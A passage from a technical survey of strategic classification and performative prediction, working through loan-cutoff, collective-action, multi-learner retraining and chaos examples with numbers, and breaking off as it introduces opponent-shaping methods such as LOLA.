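where $f(x')$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of getting from $x$ to $x'$. The decision-maker wants to sort people correctly by their original features and picks the rule with their response in mind. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then gives a best response.

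### A loan with a published cutoff

Suppose a loan is worth 1 to every applicant, raising a credit score costs 0.1 a point, and only people with an original score of 600 or above should qualify. Nobody will pay more than 1, so nobody will add more than ten points. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 600, everyone from 590 upwards gets a loan. A cutoff of 610 restores the right group, because an applicant at 600 can just reach it and one at 599 can't. (People who would exactly break even make the effort here. Hardt and colleagues assume that they stay put, which would shift the boundary by a point.)

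An example with 100 applicants, one at each whole score from 550 to 649, shows how the distribution map works. With the cutoff at 600, the ten people from 590 to 599 all raise their scores to 600, so the lender sees eleven applicants at 600 and none in the ten points below. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) defines the map in the same way for any model, as the distribution that results when each person in the pre-release population makes their best response.

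The incentives also determine how strongly people respond. If the lender raises the cutoff from 600 to 601, the person who started at 590 gives up and falls back ten points, while ten others each go one point higher. That is 20 points of movement among 100 people, so the sensitivity to a small change in the cutoff is about 0.2. If points were half as hard to gain, people could move twice as far and the sensitivity would be 0.4.

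A lender that overlooks all this may refit the cutoff every year. Suppose it considers lending to an unqualified applicant as bad as rejecting a qualified one, and it learns afterwards who was qualified. At a cutoff of 600, only one of the eleven applicants at 600 is qualified, so the lender raises the cutoff to 601. The next year, two of the eleven applicants at 601 are qualified, and the cutoff rises again. It stops at 605, where six of the eleven are qualified. This cutoff is performatively stable, but five unqualified people still get loans. Every cutoff from 605 to 610 is stable, but only 610 is optimal. This fits a general correspondence that Anagnostides and colleagues point out, in which stable models are like Nash equilibria and optimal ones are Stackelberg equilibria.

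With a single score, the lender can find the best rule by trying each cutoff. Hardt and colleagues show that the problem remains manageable with many features if the cost is separable, meaning that it equals a value for the new profile minus a value for the old one, or zero if the result is negative. The price of extra books is separable. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is very unlikely. Anagnostides and colleagues add that finding a rule that no single small change would improve is also hard in the worst case.

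### Who pays for a stricter rule

Under the cutoff of 610, a qualified applicant at 605 spends 0.5 on raising their score to get a loan they would have received without spending anything under a cutoff of 600. An applicant at 600 spends 1, the entire value of the loan. The totals for the 100 applicants are as follows.

| Cutoff | Unqualified people who get loans | Total cost to qualified applicants |
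|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | 0 |
| 605 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 610 | 0 | 5.5 |

Applicants put a total effort of 5.5 into raising their scores under each cutoff. The stricter cutoff shifts this effort from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. At a cutoff of 610, it is 5.5/50, or 0.11. They prove that if it always costs more to look like a better prospect, a decision-maker can't be more accurate than the naive rule without raising the social burden. This is because, under that condition, any rule is equivalent to a cutoff on the probability of a good outcome, and only a higher cutoff keeps out more of the people who adapt.

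Milli and colleagues recommend weighing a rule's accuracy against the burden it imposes. For example, they suggest that a university might drop an entrance test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test adds little to the quality of admissions. They also show that the Nash equilibrium cutoffs form a range with the most accurate cutoff at the top, like the range from 605 to 610 here. A lender can therefore choose a lower cutoff in the range, which is still stable but imposes a smaller burden.

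The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to adapt. Suppose two groups are equally qualified, but a point costs 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so members of group B can add only five points. A cutoff of 610 now turns away qualified members of group B with scores from 600 to 604, while a cutoff of 605 admits unqualified members of group A with scores from 595 upwards. Any cutoff in between leads to some of both mistakes. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that if a decision-maker has to use one rule for both groups, its errors always favour the group with lower costs, even if it knows those costs exactly.

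Hu and colleagues also found that subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. In the loan example, suppose the lender most wants to avoid turning away good borrowers and so uses a cutoff of 605. If a subsidy then lowers group B's cost to 0.1 a point, the lender can classify both groups perfectly by raising the cutoff to 610, which benefits only the lender. Group A loses its undeserved loans, and its qualified members below 610 pay more. Despite the subsidy, a group B applicant at 603 now pays 0.7 instead of 0.4, and one at 608 pays 0.2 instead of nothing.

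Milli and colleagues illustrated the problem with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the cutoff increased the burden on creditworthy black borrowers more than on creditworthy white borrowers. They used real scores but assumed how hard it is to raise one. The exercise shows which group would be burdened more if lenders became stricter, but it doesn't measure how much anyone games a score.

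### Gaming and improvement

The loan example assumes that applicants who raise their scores become no more likely to repay. Some applicants do raise their scores by opening new credit cards, but others pay off debts, which may make them more likely to repay. If the effort of raising a score from 590 to 600 makes someone a good borrower, a cutoff of 600 causes no bad loans. Raising the cutoff to 610 would then demand extra effort from good borrowers and shut out people who could have become good ones.

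Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can encourage the right kind of effort. In their example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, which improves both marks, or they can cheat on the test or copy the homework, each of which improves only one mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one. If only the test counts, students will cheat. If both marks count equally, students will study, because an hour of studying earns 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying earns 3.

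Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whether grading can get students to study depends on whether they could earn the same marks in less time without studying. Matching an hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total, so some choice of weights makes studying the best response. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying would match it. Then no grading rule that rewards higher marks could persuade students to spend all their time studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that whenever any such rule works, a simple weighted sum of the marks does too.

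The teacher has to know how each activity affects marks and which activities lead to learning. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that the need for this kind of knowledge is unavoidable. In their example, a software company prefers job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. The company has encouraged improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if good programmers merely happen to contribute more. Records of past applicants could look the same in both cases.

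Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule $f$ produces as

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y_f] - \mathbb{E}[Y],$$

where $Y$ is the quality that matters, such as programming skill, and $Y_f$ is what it would be after people respond to the rule. A positive value means improvement. They prove that anyone with a general method for designing rules with $I(f) > 0$ could use it to work out which features cause which, a problem that statisticians already know to be hard. The company can't avoid the problem by watching how applicants respond, since it would see more contributions either way. It has to find out whether their skill has changed.

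A decision rule can lead people to improve even when it relies entirely on a feature that has no effect on the desired quality. Miller and colleagues construct a case where this happens because the feature is easier to change for people who also change one of the real causes of quality. Using only features that cause the quality is therefore not a reliable shortcut, since the difficulty of changing each feature also matters.

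The same rule can encourage some people to improve and others to game it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can choose between an easy manipulation that may fail and a harder improvement that is certain to work. Those just below the cutoff always prefer manipulation. If improvement is easy enough, people further below the cutoff choose to improve. A lender who studied only applicants near the cutoff could therefore wrongly conclude that its rule encourages only gaming.

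### What people know about the rule

Hardt and colleagues assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a new rule and expect people to learn gradually. They mention romance novelists who used private chat groups to exchange tips on how to game Amazon's recommendations.

Uncertainty about the rule can make some people adapt less and others more. Suppose applicants believe that the lender's cutoff is equally likely to be 600 or 610. Reaching 600 then gives them an even chance of a loan, which is worth 0.5, so they will add at most five points to get there. If the cutoff is really 600, five unqualified people get loans instead of ten. But qualified applicants with scores from 605 to 609 will raise them to 610 for safety, at a cost of up to 0.5 each. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025)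 studies people who don't fully understand the rule or how their features affect one another, and who try to pass with reasonably high probability. Such people might work harder because they are unsure.

Secrecy therefore weakens gaming in this example, but it can also be unfair. An insider who scores 590 and knows that the cutoff is 600 can still raise their score and get a loan, while an outsider who scores 592 won't try. Kleinberg and Raghavan make this objection and add that people can often infer a secret rule from its decisions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested how much disclosure matters in a field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

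From 1994 to 2003, municipalities in Colombia interviewed households about their housing, utilities, education and family circumstances, and a fixed formula turned the answers into a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew in later years. National household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no such drop.

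Officials seem to have done much of the manipulation. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose records were suspiciously similar to other records from the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of people in a national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. In the version published in 2011, Camacho and Conover call the change corrupt behaviour.

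The formula wasn't updated during this period, so people can respond strategically even to a rule that doesn't adapt. Björkegren and colleagues cite the study as evidence of manipulation equivalent to 7% of the country's health and social security budget. As the basic theory predicts, scores bunched at the cutoff after the formula became known. But a designer who considered only households' incentives would not have anticipated manipulation by officials. Someone who has to give something up for each point has no reason to go below 47, whereas an official who copies a complete set of answers can enter a score of 31 just as easily.

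### When the decision-maker misjudges the costs

A decision-maker who tries to anticipate the response can also do harm by getting it wrong. Bracale and colleagues give an example that is simple enough to work through with numbers. An employer predicts job performance by multiplying a test score by a weight $\theta$. Before anyone prepares for the test, performance equals the score plus some noise, and scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each applicant can then add $\mu$ points at a cost of $\mu^2/2$, which raises the prediction by $\theta\mu$ but leaves performance unchanged. The best response is to add $\mu = \theta$ points. Apart from the noise, the employer's average squared error is

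$$(1-\theta)^2 + \theta^2\mu^2.$$

An employer who anticipates the response replaces $\mu$ with $\theta$ and finds that the best weight is about 0.59, with an error of 0.29. If adding points is actually ten times easier than the employer thinks, applicants add 5.9 points instead of 0.59, and the error rises to about 12. If the employer had ignored the test and given everyone the same prediction, the error would have been 1.

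Bracale and colleagues propose estimating people's costs by comparing data from before and after a release. They show that no finite number of releases can reveal every possible cost function, so they assume that the costs belong to a particular mathematical family. A rough estimate may be enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, assuming a cost for each change a spammer might make. It did better than a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong and there was little gaming.

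### Who moves first

The employer in this example leads, because applicants respond to a weight that stays in place. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the order depends on who updates more often. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best to adapt to the current filter. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them, and they have to consider how retraining will change it in response to their new messages. The spammers then lead and the company follows.

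Zrnic and colleagues prove that a company that updates its decision rule much more slowly than the population adapts ends up at the equilibrium in which the company leads, while one that updates much faster ends up at the equilibrium in which the population leads. The company can choose between these equilibria by changing how often it retrains.

In the test example, an employer who refits after every change by the applicants sets the weight to $1/(1+\mu^2)$. If applicants as a group foresee this, they choose the $\mu$ that gains them the most after the employer reacts.

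| | Points added | Weight | Employer's error | Applicants' average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer updates slowly | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Employer updates quickly | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Both sides do better when the employer updates quickly. Applicants manipulate less because they know more manipulation would make the employer trust the test less, so the employer can give the test more weight. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides also prefer the population to lead in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, when people can change their features but not the true outcome.

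This result depends on treating the population as a single player. An individual applicant has almost no effect on the weight, and would gain by adding 0.81 points when the weight is 0.81. If all applicants reason this way, the employer's refitting settles at a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32, a larger error than if it had updated slowly and anticipated them. So a company should expect to benefit from fast retraining only if the people it deals with can restrain one another. Some groups do coordinate. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to create an apparent shortage and logged back on once the pricing algorithm had raised fares.

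### Collective action

Moritz Hardt and three co-authors proposed a theory of such coordination in 2023, under the name of algorithmic collective action. A group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the population agrees to change its data in a particular way. The company then trains its model on the mixture

$$P = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)P_0,$$

where $P^*$ is the data from the group and $P_0$ is the data that everyone would otherwise have produced. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) defines the critical mass as the smallest $\alpha$ that gives the group a chosen level of success. Members no longer respond to a fixed rule, as loan applicants do, but try to change what the model learns.

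The critical mass can be tiny if the group chooses a part of the data where the model has few examples. Suppose a music service recommends whichever song most often follows the current one in its users' playlists. Of 100,000 playlists, 50 contain an obscure song, and its most common successor follows it in 20 of them. If 21 fans of a band all put the same song by the band after the obscure one, the service will recommend the band's song. These fans make up about 0.02% of users. To do the same with a hit whose most common successor follows it in 2,000 playlists, they would need just over 2% of users. But few people listen to the obscure song, so a recommendation there brings the band fewer new listeners than one after the hit.

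*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives conditions of this kind for several groups that act at once. A group's success depends on how common its signal is in its own data and how strongly the rest of the data contradict it. If the model fits its data imperfectly, the group needs a larger margin. Groups can also interfere with each other. If fans of two bands choose the same obscure song, at most one band can be the one that most often follows it.

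Groups also have to act consistently. *Sync or Sink* (2025) tested groups whose members carry out the plan imperfectly, and found that errors in the labels, which correspond to the song that fans want the service to recommend, are especially damaging. An organiser may therefore achieve more with a small, disciplined group than with a large one that makes mistakes. *Crowding Out The Noise* considers companies that train with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence a model. This should increase the critical mass, since a group's influence comes from many such records.

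Recruitment is a separate difficulty. The first fan to change a playlist achieves nothing unless about 20 others do the same, and later fans can enjoy the result without taking part. An organiser can use the theory to work out how many people are needed, but not to predict whether enough of them will join.

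## Theory: several learners that move each other's data

Drivers in one city use several navigation apps, and how long a trip takes depends on the directions all the apps give. When one company updates its app, traffic changes on the roads where its rivals collect data. The rivals retrain on the new travel times, their new directions move the traffic again, and the first company has new data to fit. The company can't treat the response to its model as a fixed property of the population, because part of the response comes from other models that are changing too.

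### Joint retraining and its equilibrium

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to $n$ learners. Learner $i$ deploys a model $\theta_i$, and its data come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_i(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$ that depends on every model in use. The learners may all receive the same data, as with travel times, or different data, as when each university receives its own applications from students who have several universities' admission rules in mind.

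In one round of joint retraining, every learner refits its model to the data that the current models produced:

$$B_i(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n) = \arg\min_{\theta_i'}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_i(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)}\,[\ell_i(z;\theta_i')].$$

The joint retraining map $B$ replaces all $n$ models at once. If it returns the same models, they form a performatively stable equilibrium, in which each model is the best fit to the data that all of them produce together. In a Nash equilibrium, each learner also accounts for how its own model changes the data.

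Suppose two video sites promote cookery videos, and creators post on both. The supply on each site is $1 + 0.2\theta_i + 0.1\theta_j$, where $\theta_i$ is the site's own weight for cookery and $\theta_j$ is its rival's. As in the example with one recommender, each site gains its weight times its supply, minus half the square of its weight.

| | Weight | Supply | Gain per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
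| Nash equilibrium | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Best joint choice | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

At the Nash equilibrium, each site counts the extra videos that its own weight attracts but ignores the benefit to its rival. Two colluding sites would promote cookery even more.

Narang and colleagues found the same order in a simulation of two ride-hailing platforms, based on records of Uber and Lyft trips in Boston. The platforms together achieved about 83% of the best joint result at the stable equilibrium and 90% at the Nash equilibrium. In another comparison, both platforms earned more when they allowed for the effect of each other's prices on demand, rather than only their own, but in most parts of the city prices rose and demand fell. The size of these effects depends on how passengers react to prices, which Narang and colleagues did not measure. They used a rule of thumb that a 50% price rise cuts demand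 by 75%.

### The reflexivity matrix

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a condition for joint retraining to settle. The condition uses two kinds of numbers and takes into account which learner affects which.

- The curvature $\mu_i$ is the least curvature of learner $i$'s average loss as its own parameters vary and the data stay fixed.
- The sensitivity $a_{ij}$ is the most that the slope of learner $i$'s average loss can change when learner $j$'s parameters move by one unit.

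The reflexivity matrix $\Gamma$ has the entries $\Gamma_{ij} = a_{ij}/\mu_i$. Each entry limits how far a change by learner $j$ can move learner $i$'s next model, and the diagonal entries cover a learner's effect on its own data. For any two sets of models $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\|B_i(\theta) - B_i(\theta')\| \le \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{a_{ij}}{\mu_i}\,\|\theta_j - \theta_j'\|.$$

The proof is the same as for a single learner, except that it sums every learner's effect on the slope of learner $i$'s loss.

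Suppose the learners start from two different sets of models, and let $d_t$ be the list of distances between each learner's two models after $t$ rounds. The bound gives $d_{t+1} \le \Gamma d_t$, so $d_t \le \Gamma^t d_0$. The powers of $\Gamma$ shrink to zero if its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Joint retraining then converges to a single stable equilibrium from any starting point. The spectral radius is the long-run factor by which a disturbance can grow per round as it passes around the network. With one learner it is $a_{11}/\mu_1$, and the condition becomes the single-learner threshold.

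To see how two stable learners can make an unstable pair, suppose that creators respond more strongly and the supply on each site is $1 + 0.5\theta_i + 0.6\theta_j$. Retraining sets each site's weight equal to its supply. If the rival keeps its weight at 0, a site that retrains settles at 2. But if both retrain from 0, both weights go 0, 1, 2.1, 3.31 and keep growing. The matrix is

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

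with eigenvalues 1.1 and −0.1, so its radius is 1.1. Taking turns doesn't help. If each site waits until the other has settled, the first settles at 2, the second at 4.4, and the first then moves on to 7.28.

Engineers at one of these sites could easily misread their own records. Hardt's method for a single learner, which divides each retraining step by the one before, gives 1.1 when both sites retrain and 0.5 when only theirs does. The 1.1 is a correct sign that the weights won't settle. But engineers who took it as a measure of their own site's influence would overestimate, by a factor of more than two, how many extra videos a higher weight attracts.

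If the radius is above 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but the weights may still converge. Suppose the first site starts signing creators to exclusive contracts, so that promoting cookery there draws videos away from the second site. The second site's supply becomes $1 + 0.5\theta_2 - 0.6\theta_1$, while the first site's supply still rises with the second site's weight. (Weights and supplies are differences from a usual level, so they can be negative.) Starting from 0, the two weights go to 1 and 1, then 2.1 and 0.9, then 2.59 and 0.19. They spiral in to 1.80 and −0.16, and their distance from that point is multiplied by about 0.78 each round. The radius of $\Gamma$ is still 1.1, because its entries measure the size of each effect but not its direction.

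Companies can lower the radius by adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda_i}{2}$ times the squared distance replaces $\mu_i$ with $\mu_i + \lambda_i$. In the original example, with a reference weight of 0, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ at both sites cuts the radius from 1.1 to 0.73. Using this penalty at only the first site can also be enough to bring the radius below 1. The radius is then 0.91, and the weights settle at 7.9 for that site and 11.4 for its rival. The size of the penalty also affects where the weights settle. When both sites use it, they settle at 2.5 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and at 10 with $\lambda = 0.2$.

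### Why the network matters

Narang and colleagues had already proved that joint retraining converges if a single number is below 1:

$$\sqrt{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \dots + r_n^2} < 1.$$

Here $r_i = \beta_i\gamma_i/\alpha_i$ is the ratio from the single-learner theorem for learner $i$, where $\beta_i$ is the smoothness, $\gamma_i$ is the sensitivity of the learner's data to all the models together, and $\alpha_i$ is the curvature. For video sites like these, the single number is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\Gamma$. It is never smaller than the spectral radius and can be much larger, because it does not depend on which learner affects which.

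Suppose four sites form a ring, and each site's supply depends only on the weight of the site before it, with a strength of 0.8. A disturbance returns to its starting site after four rounds, at 0.41 of its original size. The spectral radius is 0.8, so the ring passes the matrix test, but it fails the older test because the older number is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.8^2} = 1.6$. For a ring of 100 sites the older number would be 8, although disturbances would still shrink at the same rate.

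The next table compares the ring with two other networks of four sites.

| Network | Older number | Spectral radius | Joint retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with links of 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | Settles |
| Every site affects all four, itself included, by 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Diverges |
| One-way chain with links of 3 | 5.2 | 0 | Settles |

The first two networks have the same older number but behave in opposite ways. The chain settles within a few rounds because no effect returns to its source. But if the first site's supply rises by 1, the weights along the chain rise by 1, 3, 9 and 27. A network can therefore pass the matrix test and still turn a small change at one company into a much larger one at another.

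A network that passes the test can also be slow to settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated networks of 100 learners and found that convergence slowed sharply as the radius approached 1. At a radius of 0.99, the distance to equilibrium takes about 690 rounds to shrink to a thousandth of its initial size, or 13 years for companies that retrain weekly. In one simulated network with a radius below 1, the distance grew for a while before it shrank.

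An earlier paper, *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* (2023), studied learners that partly cooperate through one network and affect each other's data through another. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, it found an exact condition of this kind, but only for linear models with squared error. The reflexivity matrix applies to a much wider class of losses, but it gives only a sufficient condition.

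### Above the threshold

In the original two-site example, all the effects push the same way and retraining diverges at a radius of 1.1. Retraining diverges in any linear network of this kind with a radius above 1, so no test that uses only the sizes in $\Gamma$ could have a higher threshold. Mahrous and Di Pietro try to prove the stronger claim that every learning method can fail above the threshold.

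One construction uses a network with a radius of $1+\varepsilon$ and a hidden state of the world that shifts the data by a total of $\Delta$ in one of two directions. The learners know $\Gamma$ but not the direction, which is obscured by noise with a variance of $8\Delta^2/\varepsilon$. During the first $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds, any guess at the direction is wrong at least 37.5% of the time. When the models suit the wrong direction, the learners' combined loss is at least $\Delta^2/2$ for that round. Their expected combined loss, averaged over the two directions, is therefore at least about $0.19\Delta^2$ in each of these rounds, whatever method they use and even if they pool their observations.

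This result covers a short period with a lot of noise. At a radius of 1.1, it applies for five rounds, and the noise has a standard deviation about nine times the shift. At 1.01, it applies for 50 rounds, and the standard deviation is about 28 times the shift. After that, the learners may have enough data to identify the direction, and the theorem doesn't imply that their losses continue. Mahrous and Di Pietro also note that they constructed one family of hard cases and have not shown that every network above the threshold is unlearnable.

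A more serious weakness is that the proof doesn't depend on the radius being above 1. If the radius is $1-\varepsilon$ and the noise stays the same, the same steps give the same bound. The losses come from the noise, which the convergence theorem assumes is absent, so the result is poor evidence that learning becomes impossible at a radius of 1.

A computational hardness result from Anagnostides and colleagues gives a better reason to expect trouble. They studied one learner with many weights, but in their hard cases the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, so each weight could instead belong to a different company that refits it to its own data. A stable equilibrium among many simple learners whose weights have upper and lower limits can therefore be as hard to find as a stable model for one learner.

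### Small steps and chaos

Companies often adjust a model a little at a time instead of refitting it completely. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, asked whether such caution is enough to keep joint learning stable. In their model, $n$ companies predict the same outcome from a list of features $x$, and the outcome moves against their predictions:

$$y = \Big\langle \theta^0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\theta^i,\; x \Big\rangle + \text{noise}.$$

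The angle brackets denote the weighted sum of the features. Each company's weights $\theta^i$ are nonnegative and sum to 1, while $\theta^0$ describes how the outcome would depend on the features without any predictions. The number $\lambda_i$ is company $i$'s influence, which Piliouras and Yu compare to the capital of a hedge fund that moves prices by trading on its forecasts. In each round, a company multiplies every weight by $e^{-\eta g}$, where $g$ is the slope of its loss with respect to that weight and $\eta$ is the step size. It then rescales the weights so they sum to 1 again.

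For given influences, Piliouras and Yu prove that the companies converge to the stable equilibrium if their steps are small enough. They assume that every company starts with some weight on each feature, that the companies' step sizes don't differ too much, and that the equilibria meet some technical conditions. In this model the stable equilibrium also has the lowest total loss.

The second theorem instead fixes the step size first, then lets the total influence $L = \sum_i \lambda_i$ grow. It assumes two features, the same step size for every learner, and a mild condition on how the features vary together. However small the step size, the learning process becomes chaotic once $L$ is large enough. $L$ can grow because a few companies become powerful or because many small ones enter the market.

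In their simulation, all companies start with the same model, so a single number $p$, the weight on the first feature, describes them all. It changes according to

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t}{p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{20\eta(1+L)(p_t - 0.7)}},$$

and the equilibrium is 0.7. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $L = 14$, a start at 0.2 leads to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472, and the weight never settles. The erratic behaviour persisted when the companies had to estimate the slopes from samples.

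A weight close to 0.7 returns to 0.7 only if $\eta(1+L)$ is below about 0.48. If each company has an influence of 1 and the step size is 0.05, a market of eight companies settles, but a market of nine begins to oscillate. To choose a safe step size, a company therefore needs to know the others' influence as well as its own, and it needs to revise its choice when new companies enter.

Chaos here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart. Even someone who knew the update rule exactly could then fail to forecast the models far ahead, because a tiny error about the starting point would eventually matter. This problem is separate from not knowing how people will respond. The theorem doesn't show how common chaos is. The set of such starting points may be so small that most others lead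 to regular cycles. The proof also relies on companies starting with identical models, so it reveals little about rivals whose models start far apart.

### Learners with no regret

A learner's regret is its total loss so far minus the loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero whatever data arrive. Gradient descent, which moves the parameters down the slope of the latest loss, has this property for convex losses if the steps get smaller at the right rate.

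*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that if every learner uses a no-regret algorithm and the losses are bounded, their joint history is stable on average. This means that if all the models from a randomly chosen past round were redeployed, no learner could lower its expected loss by always using one fixed model instead. The result holds for any number of learners and however strongly the data respond to the models, even if a slight change in a model makes the data jump. For convex losses, any gain still possible this way after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

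This is consistent with the chaos result because Piliouras and Yu keep the step size fixed, while the no-regret guarantee for gradient descent requires it to shrink. It is also a weaker kind of stability than convergence, since the models may keep changing as long as the average over their history is stable. To reproduce that average after training, rival companies would all have to use their models from the same randomly drawn past round, and they have little reason to arrange that.

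Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result explains why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback loops. The example of the two video sites shows that this prevention may be weak. The sites' losses are bounded only if something limits the weights, so suppose each site caps its weight at 5. Both weights then rise to the cap, where the supply is 6.5 and each site would raise its weight further if it could. The sites have no regret and the outcome is stable, but only the cap has stopped the growth.

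The same method works for a learner whose data depend in any way on the entire history of its models. This covers changes that a distribution map can't represent, such as streets that a city has rebuilt for self-driving cars. The method guarantees that no fixed model would have done better, on average, on the data that actually appeared. It doesn't rule out that a different model would have led to better data. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases a stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

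### Which assumptions fail, and what anyone has measured

Mahrous and Di Pietro assume that all learners refit at the same time and find the exact minimum, but companies retrain on their own schedules and with limited data. Modest errors do limited damage below the threshold. If at most 90% of a disturbance remains after each round, errors of a given size per round leave the models at most ten times that far from equilibrium. A bigger problem is that the theory, like the one for a single learner, excludes most neural networks. It also assumes that the matrix stays fixed, whereas companies merge, enter new markets and copy each other's features.

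Cutoffs break the assumption that data change smoothly as the learners' models change. If a bank raises its minimum score by one point, the applicants it turns away may all go to a rival, whose data then change abruptly. The theory of joint retraining also leaves out learners that deliberately shape how the others learn.

None of these papers measured a reflexivity matrix in deployed systems. Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their theory only on artificial networks, and they leave it to future work to test whether the radius predicts instability in practice. They explain that each entry $a_{ij}$ is hard to estimate because it describes how learner $i$'s loss would have changed if learner $j$ had deployed something else, which nobody observes. If cookery becomes fashionable, for example, both video sites will get more videos and raise their weights, and an analyst could mistake the fashion for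 an effect of one site on the other.

Deliberate experiments could separate a learner's own effect on the data from the effects of other learners. In one method that Narang and colleagues propose, every learner adds small random changes to its decisions and compares the data with and without them to estimate both effects. The method worked in simulations where the data responded linearly. In practice, the learners would have to reveal their random changes to each other, and rival companies rarely share such information.

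In *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025) try to avoid extra experiments. They argue that learners can't calculate the constants in the older condition without knowing the distribution map. The number of samples needed to estimate the earth mover's distance between two sets of data also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their algorithm instead measures how much the slope of each learner's loss changes from one round of retraining to the next, relative to how far all the models moved. It then adjusts the losses so that they curve enough for retraining to converge. In simulations of prediction platforms, crude oil trading and ride-hailing, it reached equilibrium faster and with lower losses than five other methods.

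This approach yields one number per learner, so it can't distinguish a ring from a network in which everyone affects everyone. It also covers only the range of models that the learners have already tried, and it counts outside trends as part of the response. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) develops statistical methods to quantify uncertainty in problems of this kind, with one learner or several. Even with better statistics, estimating the effect of one company's model on another's data requires the first company's release history and the second company's data, and rivals normally keep both private.

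## Simulations with artificial agents

In a simulation, researchers can build learners designed to shape how others learn, watch them over thousands of rounds, and repeat the same encounter with one thing changed. They have done this with small programs that play simple games, algorithms that set prices, and teams of language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Agents that shape each other's learning

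A naive learner improves its policy as if the other agent's policy would stay the same. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed LOLA, a method in which an agent also works out how its opponent is about to learn. *LOQA* (2024), which presents a later method of this kind, traces to LOLA the idea of opponent shaping, which it describes as steering another agent throughout its learning.

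Let $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ be the total reward that agent 1 can expect when the two agents' policies have the parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. A naive learner moves $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $V^1$ fastest while $\theta_2$ stays fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, where $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2$ is the step that a naive opponent would take next. This step depends on $\theta_1$, so the LOLA agent can influence it. Its own update is

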